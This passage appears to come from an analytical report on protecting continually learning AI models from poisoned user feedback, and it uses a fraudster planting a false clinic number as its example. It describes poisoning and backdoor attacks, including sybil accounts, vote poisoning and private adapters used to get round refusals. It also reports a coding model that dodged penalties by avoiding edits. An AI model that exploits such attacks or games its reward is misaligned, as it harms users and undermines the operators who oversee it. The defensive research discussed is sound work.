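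The classifier handled disguised abuse worse with any of the four defences in the table than with no defence. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data held no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the model had nothing to counter the trolls' labels. The clinic's fraudster is closer to these trolls than to the ones who reverse obvious labels, since every message he sends looks ordinary.

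Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then tried per-user removal on feedback from real people. Adults in the United States had talked with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot, and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down 94,428 times. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a reply was good, and tested it on replies that three paid crowdworkers had all rated the same way. Dropping feedback from users who often disagreed with the model raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%.

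Better labels made a much larger difference. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user feedback brought it to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also supplied the test answers, which favours the model trained on their labels. Still, a fairly small set of labels from people the operator had chosen helped more than four times as many labels from the public did.

An operator who ignored everyone who misbehaves would also lose some useful feedback. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 30% of participants held such conversations or sent toxic messages. In the adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of the replies that got no feedback, so a thumbs up still carried some information. Xu and colleagues think much of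 the feedback from the participants who misbehaved was genuine.

### Newcomers, shared accounts and patient attackers

Neither paper tests what sender history does to somebody who has none. The soft method shows the problem in its formula. The score of a message $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, $g(x)$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the clinic assistant scored messages this way, with $\alpha=0.5$. The model still believes in the old telephone number, so any message with the new one has an $f$ close to 0.

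| Sender of the new number | Average of other messages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a long, accurate record | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Fraudster who first sent twenty accurate messages | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Troll | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Patient writing for the first time | none | undefined |

The operator has to choose how much to trust the patient in the last row by default. If the default is generous, the fraudster can exploit it by opening a new account for each message. A strict default makes the system ignore first-time patients, which matters because a clinic's patients may write to an assistant only once or twice a year.

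The fraudster in the second row built up trust with harmless messages. With twelve accounts he needs 240 accurate messages, which a language model could write in minutes. The model being trained would learn something useful from them. But his record gives the operator no reason to doubt the harmful message that follows. The combined method would remove that message, but it would also remove the honest patient's, because both conflict with the model's predictions.

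Judging users by how often they disagree with the model penalizes honest users who report something new. The effect is worst for people whose messages are always unusual. Suppose the operator removes every user more than half of whose labels differ from the model's predictions, and 60% of an honest user's labels differ because the model is inaccurate on her dialect. If her labels are independent of one another, her chance of removal rises from 63% after ten labels to 97% after a hundred.

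Shared accounts also make it unclear who sent each message. If a receptionist, two nurses and a teenager use the same login, per-user removal either keeps the teenager's jokes or throws out the nurses' corrections. The combined method does better in principle, since it can drop single messages from a user it keeps.

### Learning from what users say afterwards

An operator can judge a model's attempts at tasks by how the user reacts. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models that work by day and train an adapter at night on the attempts a judge has accepted. The 127 runs lasted up to a year and used simulated users. None included an attacker, so every bad lesson came from an honest misunderstanding.

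In most runs, the model did 30 online shopping tasks a day for a user and took regular exams scored from 0 to 100. When the lessons were chosen using the benchmark's scoring, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the average reached 55 on day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In the year-long runs, where the model also took the user's words into account, the average ended at 5.

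Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge, which reads only the request and the user's reaction and is never updated. The second version of this judge was run with simulated users who behave more like real people, and it treated polite replies as approval. After one attempt in which the learning model bought nothing, the user wrote "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this attempt its top score. In three of the five runs, the model learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Its scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, because it had stopped buying things.

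So few lessons could do this because they were a large share of the first night's training. In the 20 runs that used any version of the reader, that night brought zero to six lessons, so one failure could make up most of the training. Seven of those runs learned from a failure that night, and six of the seven ended with scores of 3 or lower.

The third version first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as success, down from 15.8%. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59%, down from 70%. After 14 days, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, against 63 for runs that learned from the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after a single failure was accepted as a success.

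By day 60, the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They took in about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs with the true outcome, and learned from only 10–13% of their own successes. If we treat the reader as a filter and the successful attempts as the honest data, the filter's false positive rate was 87–90%.

A shortage of lessons is a plausible reason for the decline, but Kongsilp did not establish it, and earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for 14 days. Limiting a run with the true outcome to two lessons a day would test this explanation.

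Even a reader that interprets every user's reaction correctly can learn only what the user knows. Kongsilp also ran the models as customer-service agents, with a simulated customer who could not see the company's database to check whether the agent had made the right change. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it had failed to do so. The reader understood such customers correctly, yet the agent had failed in about 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted as lessons.

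In the runs that relied on thanks, the larger model's success rate across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Some of that drop had another cause, since the rate also fell to 13% in the runs that learned only from true successes, most of which came from airline tasks. On airline tasks, the runs that learned from true successes ended at 35%, while those that relied on thanks averaged 2%. There were only three runs of each kind.

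The clinic's patients are in the same position as these customers. A patient who thanks the assistant for a telephone number has not dialled it yet, so what she does afterwards is better evidence of whether the answer helped. She might, for instance, come back an hour later and ask for the number again. Kongsilp proposes learning from such actions, including returns, edits and cancellations, because people do not cancel things out of politeness. Nobody has yet shown that this works over long periods, and the evidence arrives after a delay.

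### Votes from an attacker

Some users react in bad faith. Hillel and colleagues showed that a single ordinary user's votes can change a model for everybody. In one of their experiments, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which a model chose a false financial headline over the true answer from 34% to 73%. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

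The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing between two. False facts appeared in written answers only after far more poisoning. In one test, 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, and the false facts appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of written answers with only 200 poisoned examples. The models were open ones with about 7 billion parameters, and commercial services may have protections that the researchers could not test.

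If a system records which account sent each piece of feedback, it can cap how much any one account contributes on one subject. An honest person seldom votes a hundred times for the same claim, so a cap would stop the simplest attack, in which one account votes repeatedly, and leave nearly all honest feedback alone. It would not stop somebody who spreads the votes over a hundred accounts.

### Confirmation from independent sources

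All of the fraudster's accounts and votes come from one person, so they count as only one source, however many there are. Louck's rule therefore requires independent sources, such as an internal registry and a bank's confirmation, and does not count two copies of one web page as independent.

Suppose an operator can look up telephone numbers in outside records, each of which lists a real change within a week 80% of the time and wrongly lists a fraudulent number 5% of the time.

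| Rule | Real changes accepted | Fraudulent numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 80% | 5% |
| Both of two records | 64% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three records | 90% | 0.7% |

These figures assume that errors in the records are independent. If all three records copy the same directory, checking three is no better than checking one. Requiring two out of two records to confirm a change cuts the accepted fraud to a twentieth, but it also rejects more than a third of the real changes, mostly because the records have not been updated. Patients often learn a new number before any directory lists it, which is when their messages are most useful.

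The operator could check the clinic's number against the official register or a recorded announcement on the old line. A web search is a poor substitute, because scammers have already planted numbers that Google's AI Overviews later repeated. If the register shows the new number, the system can learn it from the register itself. The twelve messages are still useful because they showed which of thousands of clinic entries needed checking.

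Outside records exist mainly for public facts. They don't cover how a user likes her answers, and a stranger can't confirm that either. They also can't be used to check whether an unusual phrase is ordinary in someone's dialect, but other speakers of the dialect can confirm it.

Confirmation by other users works least well for small groups. Suppose each patient of a clinic has a 1% chance of reporting a changed number on a given night, and the system accepts the change if three different patients report it that night. A clinic with 1,200 patients can expect twelve reports, so its change will almost certainly be accepted. A clinic with 60 patients can expect fewer than one report, and its change has about a 2% chance of being accepted. Checking the register works equally well for both clinics, provided that a single report is enough to prompt the check.

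## What can a system do besides accept or reject?

Even after checking every available source, an operator may not know whether twelve messages about a clinic's new telephone number are true. The system can learn a little from each message, wait, give the new number only to some users, or accept it and keep the means to undo the update. All of these options disadvantage honest users, usually because the system learns from them more slowly or passes on less of what they taught it.

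### Limiting what one account can change

Suppose the assistant keeps a score for the clinic and switches to the new number when the score rises from 0 to 1. Each account can move the score by at most 0.01 a night. If five patients report the new number every night, the score rises by 0.05 a night and the assistant switches after 20 nights. The cap is the same for honest and fake accounts, so five fake accounts would also need 20 nights, and a hundred would need one.

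Twenty nights may be long enough for the clinic to notice a fraud, but the cap limits honest patients more than the fraudster, whose accounts can report every night. If each patient reports the change once, the assistant needs reports from a hundred patients, and a clinic with 60 patients can never push the score above 0.6.

To limit changes to a model's weights, the operator can add up the gradients from one account's messages and shrink the total if it exceeds a limit. This most reduces the effect of the messages the model would learn most from. In the earlier example, the clinic's new number pushed on the model with a strength of 0.999 and the old one with 0.02, so a limit of 0.1 would cut the first push by nine-tenths and leave the second unchanged.

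Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, studied how much harm an attacker can do to a learner that updates after every example. Their simplest learner keeps a running average. Without the defences they add to it, the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_t+\eta\, z_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current estimate, $z_t$ the new example and $\eta$ the influence of one example. Suppose 5% of the examples are poison, each 10 away from the true average. The estimate then settles about 0.5 away from the truth, whatever $\eta$ is. A smaller $\eta$ delays the damage without reducing its final size. A filter that admits only examples within 4 of the truth would cut the final error to 0.2.

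The attacker in this work can watch every update and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. Bose and colleagues compute a certificate, an upper limit on the long-run damage that any such attacker can do, and then choose the learner's settings to minimise

$$b+\kappa\, c$$

where $b$ is the expected loss without an attack, $c$ is the certificate, and $\kappa$ says how much the operator cares about the worst case. Suppose one setting has a normal loss of 1 and a worst case of 5, and a more cautious setting has a normal loss of 1.5 and a worst case of 2. The cautious setting wins only if $\kappa$ is above about 0.17. Nothing in the data fixes $\kappa$, so the operator has to decide how much everyday accuracy to give up.

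The method also needs a collection of plausible honest datasets in advance, and settings tuned on them may work badly on a new kind of honest data. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary by the company that employs one of the researchers, describes a test on 50 synthetic bell-curve distributions. The researchers tuned the defence on ten of them, and it estimated the averages much better than a learner with no defence. Bose and colleagues worked out certificates only for averages and linear classifiers, so the method can't yet certify a language model.

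Limiting each update doesn't necessarily limit the total harm. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported that harm can build up unnoticed in an image classifier that learns from a stream of data. The classifier's accuracy still looked normal after 1,000 poisoned updates, but one more update cut it from 82% to 28%, even though the training limited the size of every gradient.

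### Holding the weights near their old values

The penalty $H_t$ in Hu and Duan's formula limits how far a whole batch can move the model. Hu and Duan use a case with one weight to show what it does. If the night's data points to the value $y_t$, the update becomes

$$w_t=\frac{1}{1+H_t}\,y_t+\frac{H_t}{1+H_t}\,w_{t-1}$$

Suppose the weight is the assistant's estimate of how many days patients wait for an appointment. The table compares three fixed penalties. In the third column, one night's data is poisoned and points to a value 10 days too high. In the last column, the real waiting time changes permanently.

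| Penalty $H$ | Share of each night's data learned | Error after one poisoned night | Nights to learn 90% of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 day | 22 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.1 days | 230 |

The strongest penalty almost removes the effect of a night of poisoned data, but with it the assistant would give a wrong waiting time for most of a year after a real change.

If the attacker poisons every night in the same direction, the penalty stops helping. With $H=9$, the model moves nine-tenths of the way to the false value in 22 nights, just as it would to a true one. Hu and Duan's main limit is based on this case. Penalties weak enough to let the model's starting error disappear also let the attack move the model all the way to the false value. Stronger penalties leave part of the starting error in place forever, even if nobody attacks.

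The theory is about whether a model's error falls towards zero over a sequence of training stages. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned stages grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below some fixed number. An attack is shifted if the poison pushes consistently in one direction, and non-shifted if it averages out to zero, like noise. An attack's size in each stage counts as bounded if it grows more slowly than the number of stages.

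| How often | Size | Direction | What Hu and Duan prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No penalty can guarantee that the error vanishes |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No penalty can guarantee that the error vanishes |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | The error vanishes if the system also checks its updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | The error vanishes, and faster with a specially designed penalty |

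The two positive results hold for linear models, and the last one for a special case of them.

A fraudster who sends twelve messages every night is running a frequent, shifted attack, so the theory offers no guarantee against him. How much that matters depends on what other data the model receives. Twelve false messages a night about a hospital's visiting hours would cause only a tiny error if thousands of people mention the true hours. Few people mention the clinic's telephone number, so his messages could be all the evidence the model has about it.

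For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan add a check to the penalty. It computes a score by comparing the updates from the last two stages in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score rises well above its recent average, the system discards both stages, because either could be the poisoned one, and returns to the weights from before them. Rejecting every large update would also reject the honest stage after a successful attack, because that stage causes a large update as it corrects the damage.

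The check was tested on two image datasets, each split into 100 stages, ten of them poisoned at random. It found every attack in both. On the harder dataset, where training changed only the last layer of a pretrained model, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. If no two poisoned stages were adjacent, removing the ten would also have removed about ten of the 90 honest stages. For an assistant that learns from 100,000 messages a night, one alarm would discard two nights of data, or 200,000 messages, to remove perhaps twelve poisoned ones.

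The guarantee assumes that the correct answer is the same at every stage. Hu and Duan's formula for the score includes a term for the difference between what the model would learn from clean data at each of the two stages, and a large real change makes that term large. Because the score uses only the latest two stages, a lasting change would probably raise one alarm when it arrived, then pass once two successive stages agreed. A lasting attack would pass in the same way, which fits the limit they prove for frequent attacks.

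The penalty in this proof grows with the amount of past data. In a model with one weight, it makes the model roughly the plain average of every stage so far, which is sensible if the true value never changes. If the true value changes after 100 stages, the model needs about 100 more to get halfway to the new value, and about 900 to get nine-tenths of the way. An operator who expects real change would have to weaken the penalty, which would also let poisoned data move the model further.

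The exact check must also store about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or three trillion when $p$ is a million. Hu and Duan suggest an approximation whose storage grows only in proportion to $p$.

Instead of using the penalty, a system can store old clean examples and replay them. Under infrequent attacks, a replay method held up better than a standard penalty method without the check, because the clean examples helped the model recover. It did much worse than the penalty methods under frequent attacks with noise.

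### Two models side by side

Even a good filter can fail if the model trains for long enough. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) tested eight existing defences on image classifiers that a server trains from the updates of many clients. Attackers made up 3% of the clients, and training ran for 12,000 rounds. On handwritten characters, the backdoor eventually worked almost every time against all eight defences.

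Small filtering errors add up over many rounds. In each round the server picks 50 clients, of whom 1.5 on average are attackers, and each attacker holds ten poisoned images. If the filter removes 90% of these images, one or two still get through per round, or about 18,000 over the whole run. They all carry the same trigger and the same false label, so they push the model in the same direction. The honest images don't contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract this.

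Stopping training early can prevent this build-up if the model learns its ordinary task before it learns the backdoor. With 3% attackers, the model classified 99% of ordinary images correctly at a point where the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time. With 25% attackers, it learned the backdoor first. So early stopping works only when the poison is scarce, which a filter can achieve without removing all of it. But a model that stops training early can't adapt to later changes in the data.

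Wang and colleagues therefore train two models. The backbone learns from every client in every round, with no filter, so it acquires the backdoor. The shadow model checks only the class the attacker wants the classifier to choose. If the attacker sticks white squares on stop signs and labels them as yield signs, that class is "yield sign."

1. The backbone trains on everything until its accuracy on yield signs stops changing.
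2. Each client sends the server an average of the backbone's internal activations on its yield signs. The server marks the clients whose averages look unusual.
3. A new shadow model trains from scratch on the remaining clients, and stops once its accuracy on yield signs levels off.
4. If the backbone's accuracy on yield signs later moves by more than two percentage points, the server treats this as a shift in the data, throws the shadow model away and starts again from step 1.
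5. When somebody submits a picture, the backbone classifies it. If its answer is anything but "yield sign", that answer stands. If it is "yield sign", the shadow model decides.

The table shows how often the backdoor worked after long training, for this pair of models and for whichever existing defence did best.

| Attackers' share of clients | Characters, best existing defence | Characters, two models | Photographs, best existing defence | Photographs, two models |
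|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| 45% | 98.8% | 5.0% | 88.9% | 18.7% |

On the characters, the pair still classified more than 99.5% of ordinary images correctly.

They also tested the pair with 15% attackers and a change in the data partway through, after which each client had only one image, rather than ten, of each of the digits 2 to 5. After the change, the pair classified 99.7% of ordinary images correctly, and the backdoor worked 1% of the time. A shadow model that made all the decisions itself did clearly worse because it had seen too few of the newly rare digits, which the backbone had learned while they were common. Using the pair helps with rare honest data because the unfiltered backbone still learns from clients that a filter would have excluded, and most of its answers reach the user unchecked.

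The loss falls on the one class that the shadow model protects. The server removes about one and a half times the estimated number of malicious clients. If the estimate is 15% of 50 clients, it removes about eleven, so it removes three or four honest clients even when it catches every attacker, and about eleven when there are no attackers. Honest clients whose yield signs look unusual are the most likely to be removed. After a real change in that class, the system has no trained replacement for the shadow model until the backbone has stabilized again.

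The backbone would learn the clinic's new number from the twelve messages. But if the filter had marked those messages, the system would consult a shadow model trained without them whenever the backbone was about to give the new number, and the patient would get the old one.

The design also requires the operator to know roughly which class the attacker is aiming at, though with 30% attackers and ten classes, ruling out a single class was enough. Clients must reveal something about their data, too. When clients had different handwriting and each sent only one average over all its images, the backdoor worked between 57% and 74% of the time. Averages taken within the target class reduced this to between 3% and 11%. Wang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, whose possible answers are fixed in advance.

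### Holding data back

A quarantine keeps a suspicious message out of tonight's update without deleting it. If the assistant's filter marks 5% of 100,000 messages a day and the operator holds each for two weeks, 70,000 messages are waiting at any time. That much text is easy to store but too much for anyone to read, so the system needs a rule for releasing messages. It could release a message when later reports from independent senders or an outside record support it.

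Whether to wait depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose 30 people a day ask for the clinic's number. If the change is real, a two-week hold sends 420 of them to a dead line. If the change is fraudulent and would take two weeks to discover, accepting it at once sends 420 people to the fraudster. An operator who thinks a call to the fraudster is twenty times as bad as a call to a dead line should accept the number at once only if it is more than 95% likely to be genuine. If an unusual request only affects the style of answers, a mistake does little harm, so by the same reasoning the operator would release the message almost immediately.

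This calculation assumes that an answer will arrive within the two weeks, but there is little evidence that it will. Waiting did not improve the transcripts from Mouchon and Lainault's system for telling speakers apart, which did not update its weights. No one has measured how many real changes a quarantine would delay, or how many attacks it would catch, in a model that does update its weights.

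### Keeping an update within one user or group

An operator can also limit who receives an update. With a separate adapter for each user, the model could learn from one user's messages without changing for anyone else, so a fraudster's messages would affect only the fraudster's own version. Feng and colleagues found that an attacker can still use a private adapter to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so separate adapters protect other users but not the service as a whole.

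Scoped learning works well for preferences, because one user's wish for short answers doesn't need to affect anyone else. It works badly for news. The assistant would learn the clinic's new number only for the twelve patients who reported it, who already know it, and the clinic's other patients would still get the old one. Speakers of a rare dialect would keep whatever their own messages taught the model, but each of them would have to teach it separately.

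A system can also share what it learns with a group of users, rather than with just one user or with everyone. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of its code-writing model for particular organisations, or for kinds of work with unusual coding patterns. They present this as specialisation, and it is only a plan so far. A version for one organisation would also confine a poisoned lesson to that organisation, though a careless or hostile employee would contribute a larger proportion of its data than of the data from all Cursor users. For the clinic, the operator could share the new number with that clinic's patients first, then with more people as confirmation came in. This would limit the harm from a fraud while still informing the people who most need the number.

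### Testing before release

Cursor tests each new version of its model before release and also compares versions in live use. In one comparison, some users got the new version and others the old. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often, and its users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Averages like these would reveal an update that made the model worse for most people, but they would not reveal that the model had learned a single false fact.

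Monitoring the model's behaviour after release can catch other faults. Jackson and colleagues' model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code that it didn't write. They noticed in their monitoring that the share of answers containing an edit had begun to fall, and they changed the reward. No attacker was involved, and the drop was large enough to show up across all users. They don't discuss users who send false signals on purpose, so their account gives no evidence on whether the same monitoring would catch them.

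The measures that operators usually watch may also fail to reveal poisoning. Accuracy stayed steady through 1,000 poisoned updates in Pang and colleagues' experiment, and on one of Hu and Duan's datasets it gave no clear sign of the poisoned stages. For a more targeted test, an operator could ask the old and new models the same few thousand factual questions and list the answers that changed. The clinic's number would be on that list whether or not it was genuine, so the test can't verify the number, but the list would show the operator what to look up. The test finds a changed fact only if someone thought to ask about it.

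### Going back to an older version

An operator who has saved earlier weights can undo a mistake by going back to them, but the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more later learning is lost. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours, so a fault found after a week may have been followed by more than 30 updates. An assistant that updates once a night and goes back a week would lose what it learned from about 700,000 messages because of the fraudster's twelve.

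The operator can recover most of it by keeping the week's messages, removing the twelve and repeating the updates. That requires recording which messages went into which update, and storing users' messages for longer than some of them might like. It also works less well when the system learns from reactions to its own answers, because after a rollback the week's honest reactions concern versions of the model that are no longer in use. Jackson and colleagues want the model in training to be the one that produced the answers users reacted to, because learning from reactions to another model's answers is harder and makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.
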